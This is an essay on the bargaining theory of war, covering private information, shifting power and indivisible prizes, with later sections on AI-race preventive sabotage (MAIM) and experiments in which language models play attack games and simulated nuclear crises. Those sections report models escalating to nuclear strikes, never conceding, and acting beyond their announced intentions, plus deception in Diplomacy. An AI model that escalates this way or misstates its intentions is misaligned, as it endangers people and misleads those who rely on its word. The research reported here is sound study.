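Suppose A would win a war seven times in ten, and fighting would cost it 0.05 of the prize. B's cost is either 0.05 or 0.15, and only B knows which. To avoid a war, B would give up at most 0.75 of the prize if its cost is low and at most 0.85 if its cost is high. A can demand 0.75 and be sure of getting it, or demand 0.85 and risk a war.

If B fights, A gets its war payoff of 0.65. The safe demand gives A 0.75. With the larger demand, A gets 0.10 more than that if B's cost is high and 0.10 less if B's cost is low. A therefore makes the larger demand when it thinks the chance of a high-cost B is more than one half. If that chance is 0.7, the larger demand brings A 0.79 on average, and war breaks out three times in ten. When war does break out, A hasn't made a mistake, because the risk was worth taking given what it knew.

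B can't prevent the war just by telling A how much fighting would cost it. A low-cost B would truthfully say its cost is low, but a high-cost B would say the same, because it keeps an extra 0.10 if A believes it, so A learns nothing from the claim. In 1939, Stalin's negotiators repeatedly pointed to islands on a map and asked the Finns whether they would give them up. According to Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, the Finns realised what the Soviets were trying to find out and refused to cooperate.

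Sechser argues that more power makes a state's threats more likely to fail. When A is stronger, it suffers less in a war and does more harm to B, whatever B's type. A can therefore gain more from the larger demand, and it loses less if B refuses. The table gives an example in which B's high cost of war is always three times its low cost.

| A's chance of winning | A's cost | B's cost, low or high | Safe demand | Risky demand | A gambles if the chance of a high-cost B exceeds |
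|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 or 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.08 or 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 38% |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.10 or 0.30 | 1 | none | never |

The second row fits Sechser's argument, since A now gambles on weaker evidence. But A can't demand more than the whole prize, and in the third row this limit removes the danger. Even a low-cost B would expect to lose more by fighting than by handing over everything, so A no longer needs to know B's type. Uncertainty about resolve is therefore most dangerous when one side is clearly stronger but the other could still hope to keep something by fighting.

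Private information is better at explaining why wars start than why they continue. Powell notes in *War as a Commitment Problem* that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 of them at least ten. He cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of war, the fighters usually have an accurate idea of each other's abilities and resolve.

Britain's path to war in 1939 doesn't fit well either. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions while they were unsure how much Hitler wanted. If uncertainty had been the only obstacle, they would have settled once they understood his aims. Instead, British leaders became less willing to accommodate him as they grew more certain. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, told the prime minister that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the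 East. Powell concludes that such wars need an explanation that works even when both sides know everything about each other.

### Shifting power

A commitment problem can provide one. Suppose that the prize yields 1 in every period, for ever, and that the discount factor is 0.9, which means that both sides value each period's yield at nine tenths of the one before. The whole stream is then worth 10. The declining side, D, would win a war now with probability 0.8, but from the next period on with probability only 0.4. The rising side is R. A war gives the whole stream to the winner and costs the two sides c_D and c_R. Powell's argument then runs as follows:

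1. If D attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 10 − c_D, which is 8 − c_D.
2. If D waits, the most that R can give it in this period is the whole yield of 1.
3. From the next period on, R could get 0.6 × 10 − c_R by fighting, so D can't believe any promise that would leave R with less. At most 4 + c_R remains for D.
4. D values that at 3.6 + 0.9c_R today. The best it can expect from peace is therefore 4.6 + 0.9c_R.

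D attacks if 8 − c_D is greater than 4.6 + 0.9c_R, so war follows unless c_D + 0.9c_R is at least 3.4, about a third of everything in dispute.

Both sides may regret fighting. If war reduces each side's payoff by 1, fighting now is worth 7 to D and 1 to R. Both would do better with a lasting division worth 7.5 to D and 2.5 to R, and R would promise to keep to it. But R could get 5 by fighting in the next period, so it would then demand more. D knows this in advance, so it can't rely on R's promise.

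The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If fighting costs both sides the same amount, the sudden decline leads to war whenever that amount is below about 1.8. If D's chances fell from 0.8 to 0.4 in eight equal steps, war would follow only if the amount was below about 0.4. During the slower decline, R can hand over the entire yield for several periods while it is still too weak to gain by stopping. Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by avoiding war.

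A large gap in power is no reason for preventive war if the gap is stable. D attacks because of what it expects to lose, and a side with a 90 percent chance of winning both this year and next loses nothing by waiting. But a dominant side has a lot of power to lose, and its costs of fighting may be low while its advantage lasts. In 1953, President Eisenhower considered whether the United States should attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets built a large nuclear force. In a letter that Powell quotes, he feared that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship, but the United States did not attack.

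The weaker side can have the same motive. If its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.2 to zero, it will fight now, even though it expects to lose, unless c_D + 0.9c_R exceeds 1.

### First strikes and strategic ground

Power can also shift because one side hesitates. Suppose A wins with probability 0.8 if it attacks first and 0.6 if B does, and that war destroys a tenth of the prize. A can expect 0.72 of the prize from attacking, so it accepts no smaller share. B can expect 0.36 from attacking, so it lets A have at most 0.64, and no division satisfies both. If war destroyed a fifth of the prize instead, any division that gave A between 0.64 and 0.68 would satisfy both.

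Both sides would still prefer a settlement to a war started by either of them if neither could strike during negotiations. But a side that keeps negotiating gives the other a chance to strike first. Powell therefore treats a first-strike advantage as another case of shifting power, because bargaining now makes the opponent stronger later.

Overwhelming superiority usually weakens the incentive to strike first. If the stronger side, A, wins 98 per cent of the time even when attacked, striking first can raise its chance of winning by at most 2 percentage points. This holds only if A's forces can survive a surprise attack. If one blow could destroy them, A has a large advantage only if it moves first, and both sides have a reason to attack before the other does.

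A prize may itself confer power, as the Finns feared the islands near Leningrad would. Fearon found that a dispute over such a prize need not cause a war. If each small piece of land changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the stronger side can take the land piece by piece, each time demanding as much as the weaker side will accept without fighting. The weaker side gives up more and more, and there is never a war.

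War becomes possible when one piece of territory, such as a mountain pass or river crossing, abruptly changes the odds of winning. Powell gives Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967 as examples of territory that was a source of military power. If war permanently destroys a fraction d of the prize, Powell calculates that the chance of winning must jump by at least d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points when a fifth is destroyed. If A already has a 90% chance of winning, no piece of land can raise that chance by more than 10 points, so a war could start this way only if it destroyed less than about a tenth of the prize. A very weak state is therefore more likely to lose its territory piece by piece than to fight over any one piece.

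### Why weak states resist strong ones

The fear of further demands can nevertheless make a weak state refuse the first one. Suppose a second dispute may arise after A and B settle the first, and both sides value it half as much. In the earlier example, a high-cost B would give up 0.85 if it expected no further demands. The possibility of a second dispute gives it a reason to resist in the first, because A will then take it for a low-cost B and ask for 0.75 instead of 0.85 the next time. Since the second dispute is worth half as much, that difference of 0.10 is worth 0.05 to B now, and the most it will concede in the first dispute falls from 0.85 to 0.80. Sechser concludes that a state making threats would do better if it could also credibly promise not to make more.

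Powerful states find this promise hard to make. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* distinguishes the threat to punish defiance from the assurance that compliance will bring restraint. A target has to believe both, or it gains nothing by complying. Greater power makes the threat more credible and the assurance less so, since a strong state could easily make further demands. The article reports supporting evidence from a survey experiment in which a representative sample of Americans considered a hypothetical dispute with China. On this view, strong states need a reputation for restraint as much as one for carrying out threats.

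A compellent threat demands a change, such as the surrender of territory, while a deterrent threat is meant to prevent one. States usually make compellent threats against much weaker opponents, yet the threats often fail. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) attributes this partly to the reputation that a target loses by giving in. He argues that the target would comply if the challenger recognised this loss and made up for it by demanding less or offering something in return, but that strong challengers are more likely to underestimate the loss and offer too little. He illustrates the argument with the Soviet demands on Finland, and he applied it to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse*.

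The record of American threats is consistent with these arguments. The political scientist Cebul cites a study by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin of 15 prominent cases of American coercive diplomacy. They found no complete success and more failures than partial successes. A country can still win a war after its threat fails, however. Iraq ignored the demand to leave Kuwait in 1990, and the American-led coalition then drove its army out.

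Scholars disagree about how to read larger collections of cases. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) presents a data set of such threats. A critic on the political science blog Duck of Minerva pointed out that, taken at face value, the data imply that military weakness is an asset, because threats succeed more often when they come from states with less conventional power than their opponents, or from states without nuclear weapons. The critic finds this hard to reconcile with centuries of thinking about power.

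Sechser's own theory could resolve the difficulty, because in it strong states demand more. If a weak state demands a fishing licence and gets it while a strong one demands a province and is refused, their success rates are poor evidence of how useful power is. The theory also predicts that threats succeed more often against targets known for their resolve, since challengers ask less of them. Testing either idea would require comparing demands of similar size.

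Resistance isn't always the best policy for the weaker side. Treisman (2004) considers the usual presumption against appeasement far too strong. Opponents of appeasement argue that giving in to one challenger encourages others, but a small state that loses its army defending one border has less left to defend the next.

### Prizes that nobody can divide

Some disputes seem to leave no room for compromise. Fearon's examples are abortion in domestic politics and which prince should sit on the Spanish throne. He doubts that such cases explain many wars, because states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain, or take turns.

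Powell argues that indivisibility never removes the bargaining range. If A would win a war over a throne with probability 0.7, and the war would destroy a fifth of the throne's value, fighting is worth 0.56 of the original value to A and 0.24 to B. Drawing lots with the same odds would be worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, which is better for both.

Two parties in a contract dispute avoid the cost of a trial in a similar way when they agree to binding arbitration. Arbitration works only if the loser has to accept the result, and nothing forces a state that loses a draw to accept it. The state could refuse to give up the throne and fight anyway. Powell concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem.

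His argument also covers parties that like to gamble, such as a weak party that couldn't survive on any share it could get in peace. If war gave that party one chance in a thousand of keeping everything, a lottery with the same odds would offer it the same gamble without the fighting.

A wide gap in power makes such a draw harder to trust. Suppose that A has a 0.9 chance of winning a war, and that war would again destroy a fifth of the value. If A loses the draw, it can expect 0.72 from breaking the agreement and fighting, while B can expect only 0.08 if it loses. B would therefore have to trust A to accept a loss when A could gain much more by fighting than B could in the same position.

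Political scientists have also asked why people come to see some prizes as indivisible. Powell cites Ron Hassner, who links this view to sacred places and long-running territorial disputes, and Stacie Goddard, who attributes it to how the parties justify their claims. If they are right, a territory that two governments could have divided early in a dispute may be much harder to divide a generation later.

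### Leaders who don't bear the costs

The discussion so far has treated each side as one person. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli separate the leader from the country. They measure a leader's political bias as his share of the gains from war divided by his share of the costs. An unbiased leader has a ratio of 1, and the ratio is higher for a leader who keeps much of the loot while others die in the fighting.

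In one example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each country a tenth of its wealth, and the winner takes 40 per cent of what the loser had. Each country's expected gain from the chance of victory is 20, and its expected loss from the fighting and the risk of defeat is 30. An unbiased leader therefore stays at peace, while a leader with a bias above 1.5 wants war.

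If the other country has an unbiased leader, it can buy peace, because a payment of 10 satisfies a leader with a bias of 3 and the other country would lose 10 on average in a war. If both leaders have a bias of 3, no payment prevents the war. Two unbiased leaders never fight if they can make binding agreements. Jackson and Morelli use this to explain why democracies rarely fight each other, assuming that democratic leaders tend to be less biased.

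Citizens may still want a biased leader. In the example, the country with the more aggressive leader receives 10 and never has to fight. The strategy fails if the other country adopts it too.

When one side is sure to win, it may attack even without bias. Suppose the richer country has 120, the poorer one has 100, and the richer one always wins. With the same costs and spoils, conquest brings the richer country 40 and costs it 12. The poorer country would pay up to 50 to avoid a war, and 28 would be enough if the richer country kept its word. Without a binding promise, no payment would prevent an attack, because even after receiving 50, the richer country would gain 20 by attacking, at a cost of 17.

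Jackson and Morelli point out that a payment leaves the victim with less to steal and gives the aggressor more to lose, but may also improve the aggressor's odds of winning. If those odds change sharply, a large payment can cause a war that a smaller one would have prevented.

Powell describes how rivalry within a country can lead it to war. Suppose that a governing faction keeps four fifths of the state's resources while in office and gets one fifth if it loses office. Its chance of staying in office is 0.5 in peace and 0.9 after a victory. A war that destroyed 30 per cent of the resources in dispute would be very bad for the country. Under Powell's formula, the faction would still choose it over any division the other state would accept if the country's chance of winning was above about 0.89. Because the faction relies on victory to improve its chance of staying in power, it is most likely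 to start such a war against an opponent it is almost certain to beat. Its rivals at home could prevent the war by promising it a larger share after it left office, but it has no reason to believe them.

### Overconfidence, vengeance and glory

Fearon mentions irrational leaders but leaves them out of his analysis. The economist Christopher Blattman gives them more attention in his book *Why We Fight* (2022), which treats mistaken beliefs and intangible rewards such as vengeance and glory as causes of war alongside strategic ones.

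Overconfidence about the odds can eliminate the bargaining range. A side with a 95 percent chance of winning can't overrate its chances by much, but it can badly misjudge its losses. Stalin believed that his army could easily defeat the Finns. It did win, and Finland gave up more land than he had first demanded, but Sechser cites an estimate that the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. The weaker side can overrate its chances by much more, because it may believe it has an even chance when it has almost none.

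Power may also distort how leaders see threats. Caleb Pomeroy argues in "The Damocles Delusion" (*International Organization*, 2025) that feeling powerful makes threats seem greater. If so, a dominant state might start a preventive war against a rival that was not going to overtake it.

Vengeance and glory count as benefits of fighting. Suppose war costs each side 0.05 of the prize, and A values revenge at 0.12. A then demands a share at least 0.07 above its chance of winning, while B will concede at most 0.05 above it, so they fight. When A is moderately strong, B can sometimes prevent this if it fears the war enough to concede more. But if A would win with probability 0.95 at a cost of 0.01, war with revenge is worth 1.06 to A, which is more than the entire prize B can offer. Even a modest desire for revenge may therefore be enough to cause war when a party can fight at almost no cost.

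### Attacking to stop a rival's lead in AI

Writers on AI policy have applied the logic of preventive war to the competition between the United States and China. In 2025, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage a rival's project if it threatened to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

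In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford sets out the following argument before criticising it. The first state with superintelligence could use it to build still better AI, improve its cyberweapons and speed up military research. That state might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that even a nuclear-armed opponent could not put up significant resistance. A rival that foresaw this might prefer to risk war now.

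The argument closely resembles Powell's. Suppose two states have even odds of winning today, but one expects to have no chance once the other's project succeeds. With the same discount factor and prize as before, the state falling behind attacks unless c_D + 0.9c_R exceeds 4, or two fifths of everything in dispute. The losses from a full nuclear war would probably exceed that, while those from a cyberattack on a data centre would be far smaller, as long as the other side didn't respond with something worse. The leading state could promise not to use its advantage, but it would have little reason to keep the promise afterwards.

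The proposal's defenders hope that the threat of sabotage will make everyone slow down, so that nobody has to carry it out. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on sabotage before a rival achieves dominance. A state has to judge how far a secret project has got and act in time. If it guesses wrong, it may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The private-information problem therefore returns, and the leading state has a motive to hide its progress.

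Another difficulty, raised in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that cyberattacks and covert sabotage may stop working against AI projects. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people.) States will probably protect their largest projects heavily, and many AI systems could work on finding and fixing security flaws. That would leave only the threat of missile strikes, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. A state considering a preventive attack would then have to choose between this more destructive option and not attacking.

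Others doubt that leaders will see the danger in these terms. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy institute IAPS, puts the probability of the argument's first premise at about 70 per cent. It predicts that China's awareness will grow as AI advances, but says the Chinese establishment may find talk of decisive advantages too speculative. It also questions whether even advanced technology could disable every nuclear weapon, since dozens might survive and be launched in reply. A state that could still retaliate would have less to fear from falling behind.

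In Powell's model, D attacks because of what it expects to happen, so a false belief can cause a war as easily as a true one. Similarly, the newsletter Import AI reports that a study by the research organisation RAND found the race for advanced AI makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Government advisers therefore face an awkward choice, because warning about how much AI might change the balance of power could also strengthen the case for attacking.

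Some critics would rather reduce what a state loses by coming second in the race to AGI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. They attribute the race to the expectation that the first state to achieve AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

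Under Powell's condition, if such measures led the state that falls behind to expect that its chance of winning would drop only from 0.5 to 0.4, instead of to zero, a combined cost of 0.4 would be enough to keep the peace, compared with 4 before. But its leaders would have to believe their defences would hold against a technology nobody has built yet.

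## Experiments with people and with language models

In a laboratory, researchers can change one condition at a time, such as whether a promise is binding, and count how often people fight. The participants play for money under rules like those of contest theory. "Fighting" usually means spending money, which the players don't get back, for a better chance at a prize. More recently, researchers have run similar tests on language models, AI systems that learn to write from large amounts of text.

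### Paying a rival not to fight

Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-payments and the costs of conflict*, tested whether people can avoid a contest by paying their rival. A proposer can offer a payment to a responder. In one version the payment is binding, so a responder who accepts it can't fight. In the other, the responder can take the money and fight anyway.

Theory predicts that the players will settle if the payment is binding and fight if it isn't. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the players are equally strong and the decisiveness parameter m is 1. If they fight, each spends 25 and wins half the time, for an average gain of 25, so half the prize is wasted. The responder should therefore accept any binding payment above 25, and the proposer can offer just over that and keep almost 75. If the payment isn't binding, the responder does best to take it and fight anyway. A proposer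 who foresees this offers nothing, so the two always fight.

In the experiment, 30 per cent of responders rejected binding offers, even though the offers were more generous than theory predicts. If three in ten pairs fought in the example above, the average waste across all pairs would be 15, compared with 50 if every pair fought. The real loss is probably larger, because conflict in such experiments has generally cost players substantially more than theory predicts.

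A responder who refuses an offer gives up money but isn't necessarily making a mistake. Someone who resents an offer may be willing to give up money to hurt the proposer, and a proposer who expects this has a selfish reason to be generous. If resentment explains the refusals, the bargaining range between people is narrower than their monetary costs suggest. A strong party that demands everything it could get in theory would then risk a fight even when it knows its opponent's costs exactly.

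Non-binding payments, which in theory should have had no effect, also reduced the waste, though by less than binding ones. About half of the gain came from avoided fights, and the rest came from players who still fought but spent less on fighting. With binding payments, avoided fights accounted for 98 per cent of the gain.

*Why can't we be friends?* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2014) reports a later experiment in which responders decided at the same time whether to accept a non-binding offer and whether to fight. Theory again predicts that proposers never pay, but some participants again departed from it. Some people evidently keep a promise that nobody enforces, at least when breaking it would gain them little money.

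Players can also avoid a fight by drawing lots, but a much stronger player has less reason to agree. The table gives each player's average gain from fighting over a prize of 100 when the stronger player's spending is more effective, calculated using the ratio form with m = 1.

| Stronger player's advantage per unit spent | Spent by each player | Stronger player's average gain | Weaker player's average gain |
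|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 to 1 | 22 | 44 | 11 |
| 3 to 1 | 19 | 56 | 6 |
| 9 to 1 | 9 | 81 | 1 |

An even draw is worth 50 to each player, so the stronger player should accept it in the first two rows and refuse it in the last two. The better choice changes at an advantage of about 2.4 to 1.

In *When Parity Promotes Peace*, Sheremeta and his co-authors let players settle by a random device instead of fighting. This option prevented only some of the conflicts between players of similar strength, but it also reduced conflict between very unequal players. This suggests that some stronger players agreed to a random draw when they could have expected more from fighting. However, the experimenters enforced the result, and nobody would do that for two states.

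### Whether inequality makes people fight

In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (1998), Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith ran 24 experiments with 279 people and found support for Hirshleifer's paradox of power, in which the poorer side improves its position relative to the richer side by fighting harder. This result is about how hard people fight, and a player who would fight hard might still accept a good settlement.

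Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, tested whether players of unequal strength settle less often. In one version of their game, a mediator proposed a settlement, and the balance of power did not affect how likely the players were to fight. In the other version, the players chose their own demands, and they were more likely to fight when their strengths were more unequal.

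For example, suppose two players each demand a share of a prize of 100 without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to more than 100, they fight, at a cost of 10 each. When the players are equally strong, fighting is worth 40 to each. Both would prefer an even split, and it is obvious enough that both are likely to think of it.

When one player would win a fight four times in five, fighting is worth 70 to that player and 10 to the other. The bargaining range is as wide as before, but it no longer includes an equal split. The stronger player might demand 80, to match the odds, while the weaker one demands 30, the most that the stronger could rationally concede. The demands add up to 110, so they fight. Herbst and colleagues attribute the lower efficiency of unequal pairs to this kind of uncertainty about what the other player will choose.

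Lake and Wan's view that power affects the terms of a settlement but not the probability of war fits the version with a mediator, but not the second version. Governments usually make their own demands, so the second version is probably the better guide to international disputes. They can also revise those demands during a crisis, which should reduce the number of wars that start only because two demands didn't match.

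Abbink and his co-authors (2019) also found that a balance of power was effective in keeping the peace. In their game, players can buy weapons in every round, and whoever has more can pay to strike. A strike destroys almost all of the victim's ability to earn money and leaves the victim unable to strike back. Trade that benefited both players also made attacks less likely, but it did not necessarily stop the players from wasting money on an arms race.

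Deterrence was stronger in this game when the players couldn't see each other's weapons, even though private information is one of the standard explanations for war. A player may hesitate to strike without being sure of having more weapons than the other.

A large gap in power may also do damage before anyone fights. Turchin, who studies how societies cooperate, describes a game in which a higher-ranked player proposes how to divide a sum and a lower-ranked player accepts or refuses. If the lower-ranked player refuses, a lottery weighted by rank decides who gets the money, so a player of rank 1 who refuses an offer from a player of rank 9 has a 10 per cent chance of getting it. Turchin writes that, as the weaker player, he would find these terms so unfair that he wouldn't cooperate. If many people react as he does, a strong party could lose the benefits of working with a weaker one simply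 because it can dictate how those benefits are divided.

### When the future matters more

Garfinkel and Skaperdas's two-period model implies that caring about the future can make people more willing to fight, because a single victory can end the need for weapons. McBride and Skaperdas (2014) tested this idea in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*. The players in their setting can't make agreements about arms, and open conflict leaves them in very different future positions than a settlement does. As predicted, people chose destructive conflict more often as the future became more important.

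In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley derives a similar prediction from the commitment problem. Two players repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changes, and his model predicts that they will waste more when the game is more likely to continue.

The size of the effect should depend on what war destroys. In McBride and Skaperdas's game, war destroys the same amount however heavily the players are armed. *The Costs of Conflict* adds a version in which destruction grows with the players' weapons, and predicts more cooperation in that version. Heavily armed players would gain less by fighting, even if victory still ended the rivalry.

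The results of these experiments are evidence that people respond to the chance of ending a rivalry for good. But the rules of the experiments determine what a victory achieves, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a real war offers that chance.

Expectations about the economy may matter too. Villeval and her co-authors let players either keep the status quo or challenge a rival while economic prospects declined, stayed the same or improved. Players fought most often when prospects were declining and least often when prospects were improving. The researchers can explain the difference with a model in which players also care about the psychological cost of conflict and about how their rival has treated them.

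Most of these games set one person against another, whereas states fight as groups. *Do groups fight more?* (Ke, Morath and Seelos, 2023) compared people who fought alone with people who fought in pairs, keeping the expected monetary gain from fighting the same. People were more willing to fight as part of a pair. Experiments on individuals may therefore understate how often groups would reject a settlement.

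### Attack games between language models

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, every player either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The outcomes rank as they did for Bill and Rose, with attacking in place of keeping the cap. Chupilkin told the models this ranking but gave no amounts.

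He ran 320 games, divided equally among four conditions and four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Every game stopped after ten periods if nobody had attacked, but he told the models about this limit in only one condition.

| Condition | Games that ended in war | Average number of peaceful periods before a war |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | 65% | 0.02 |
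| Three players | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two players who know when the game ends | 100% | 1.7 |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |

When players know which period is the last, they have no reason for restraint. In that period, each does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both should attack. In the period before, restraint can't bring peace later, so both should attack then too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period. The models wrote out arguments of this kind.

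A shorter future made the models fight more, whereas a longer one made McBride and Skaperdas's participants fight more. This is probably because an attack in Chupilkin's game brings no later benefit, while winning in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment improves a player's position in later rounds.

War was less common when the models could exchange non-binding messages. Chupilkin attributes this to signalling and reciprocity. But players could read each other's messages only in the following period, and the averages imply that all but about one of the 34 wars in this condition began in the first period, before any player had read a message. So the models may have shown more restraint at the start simply because they knew they could communicate.

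After a peaceful first period, two players who didn't know when the game would end almost never went to war, with or without messages. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether models keep their promises.

In the models' private notes, the reasons for attacking without communication were often that the other player might attack and that waiting was dangerous. Vulnerability and striking first were more prominent in the notes from games with three players.

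### A simulated nuclear crisis

Crisis simulations give models a story, a role and many more options. Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran wargames among invented nations in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a wargame about the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

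Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led two nuclear powers that Payne loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total. A turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement.
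2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced an intention and chose an action, which could be different. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.
4. The simulation revealed both actions at once and shifted territory towards the side that had escalated further. At the nuclear levels, an action also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating by accident.

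A side won outright once it had gained enough territory. In 12 of the games, a deadline of 12 to 20 turns also applied.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side chose an action at or above the level of a tactical nuclear strike (a nuclear strike on a military target). The table gives the results for each model. The last two columns leave out games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Reached the tactical level | Threatened strategic attack or went further | Reached strategic nuclear war | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
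|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The figure of 95 per cent is easy to misread because long games give both sides many chances to cross a threshold at least once. The 21 games contained about 650 choices, and in one of Payne's counts, 28 actions at this level came before the final turn. Even if both sides had chosen such an action on the final turn of every game, these actions would have made up only about 11 per cent of all choices. Actions at this level also include two options that only threaten a strategic attack.

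Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than the other two models'. Without a deadline, it rarely reached the tactical level and lost every game against another model, but with a deadline it always reached that level. Both of its strategic nuclear wars happened because accidents escalated a lesser choice, while Gemini once chose such a war deliberately.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, not even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their original positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may have made the models less able to give in than to escalate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous for their reputation.

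The reasons the models gave for their choices resemble those in theories of war. Claude, playing a declining power, wrote that giving way would encourage every other rival. In all the games about a rising and a declining state, the models wrote in favor of acting before the balance shifted. On the final turn of a contest over minerals, GPT-5.2 wrote that there was "no future turn to recover" and chose a nuclear strike over certain defeat.

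But Payne's prompts already contained much of this reasoning. According to its prompt, the declining power would face challenges around the world if it backed down. In the contest over minerals, the side with more territory after 15 turns would get everything. In another prompt, an opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack, and whoever struck first would survive.

Payne replies that models with identical prompts behaved very differently, so the historical setting can't have determined their choices. That's a good argument against the view that the models merely acted out the Cold War. But the prompts may still have made all three models more aggressive than they would otherwise have been. Testing this would require a comparison with calmer prompts.

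The scoring also gave the players almost nothing to gain from a deal. One side could gain territory only if the other lost it. Fighting wore down both armies but didn't reduce the value of the territory or count against the winner. If the models cared only about winning, the costs c_A and c_B were close to zero, and so was the width of the bargaining range. A refusal to concede under these rules is weak evidence about what models would do if a settlement could save both sides from large losses.

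However, Payne didn't tell the models exactly what to maximise. A model that gave weight to avoiding deaths in its imaginary war had a reason to stop, but none made even a symbolic concession. GPT-5.2 tried to limit the harm by restricting its strikes to military targets and avoiding population centres.

Payne also counted 285 conditional threats in the games, of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The opponent stepped back after only 27 per cent of them. After an action at or above the tactical nuclear level, the opponent stepped back 14 or 18 per cent of the time, depending on the count.

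Nuclear superiority didn't guarantee success either. GPT-5.2 lost the games it played without deadlines, despite an advantage of 57 to 43 in nuclear power. Payne concludes that strength is useless to a state if its opponents expect it to hold back. But in his design, the state with the stronger nuclear force had weaker conventional forces, so the losing side wasn't stronger overall.

### Whether models keep their word

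Kimbrough and Sheremeta offered people a binding settlement that they could accept or refuse, but neither Payne nor Chupilkin offered one to a model. The closest evidence comes from Payne's games, in which models announced what they would do and nobody enforced it. Claude and GPT-5.2 acted roughly as they had announced about three quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time.

Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at the middle level, which includes the first use of nuclear weapons, it went further than announced 70 per cent of the time. An opponent that had learned to trust its early statements would usually have underestimated how far it would go at the middle level. Payne treats this as a deliberate strategy, though the statistics would look the same if Claude had changed its mind more often under pressure.

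Language models have also played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances that no rule enforces. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) combined a language model with strategic planning to build a system that played at a human level. Payne writes that research on the game revealed both impressive negotiating skill and a troubling tendency to deceive. Only one player can win, as in his own simulation, so betrayal may be good play and needn't reflect how a model would treat a partner it could keep trading with.

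### How stable the models' choices are

A model can make a different choice in the same crisis when researchers repeat the question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) posed 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation in a crisis, to eight models. They varied which country the model advised and sometimes added sentences about a threat to that country's survival. They asked every question five times with the options in random order and collected about 380,000 answers.

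In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, from another Chinese developer. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation. These rates come from single questions without an opponent, so they aren't directly comparable with the share of Payne's games that crossed a threshold.

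All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, even though the scenarios were otherwise identical. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike made three models choose nuclear options more often.

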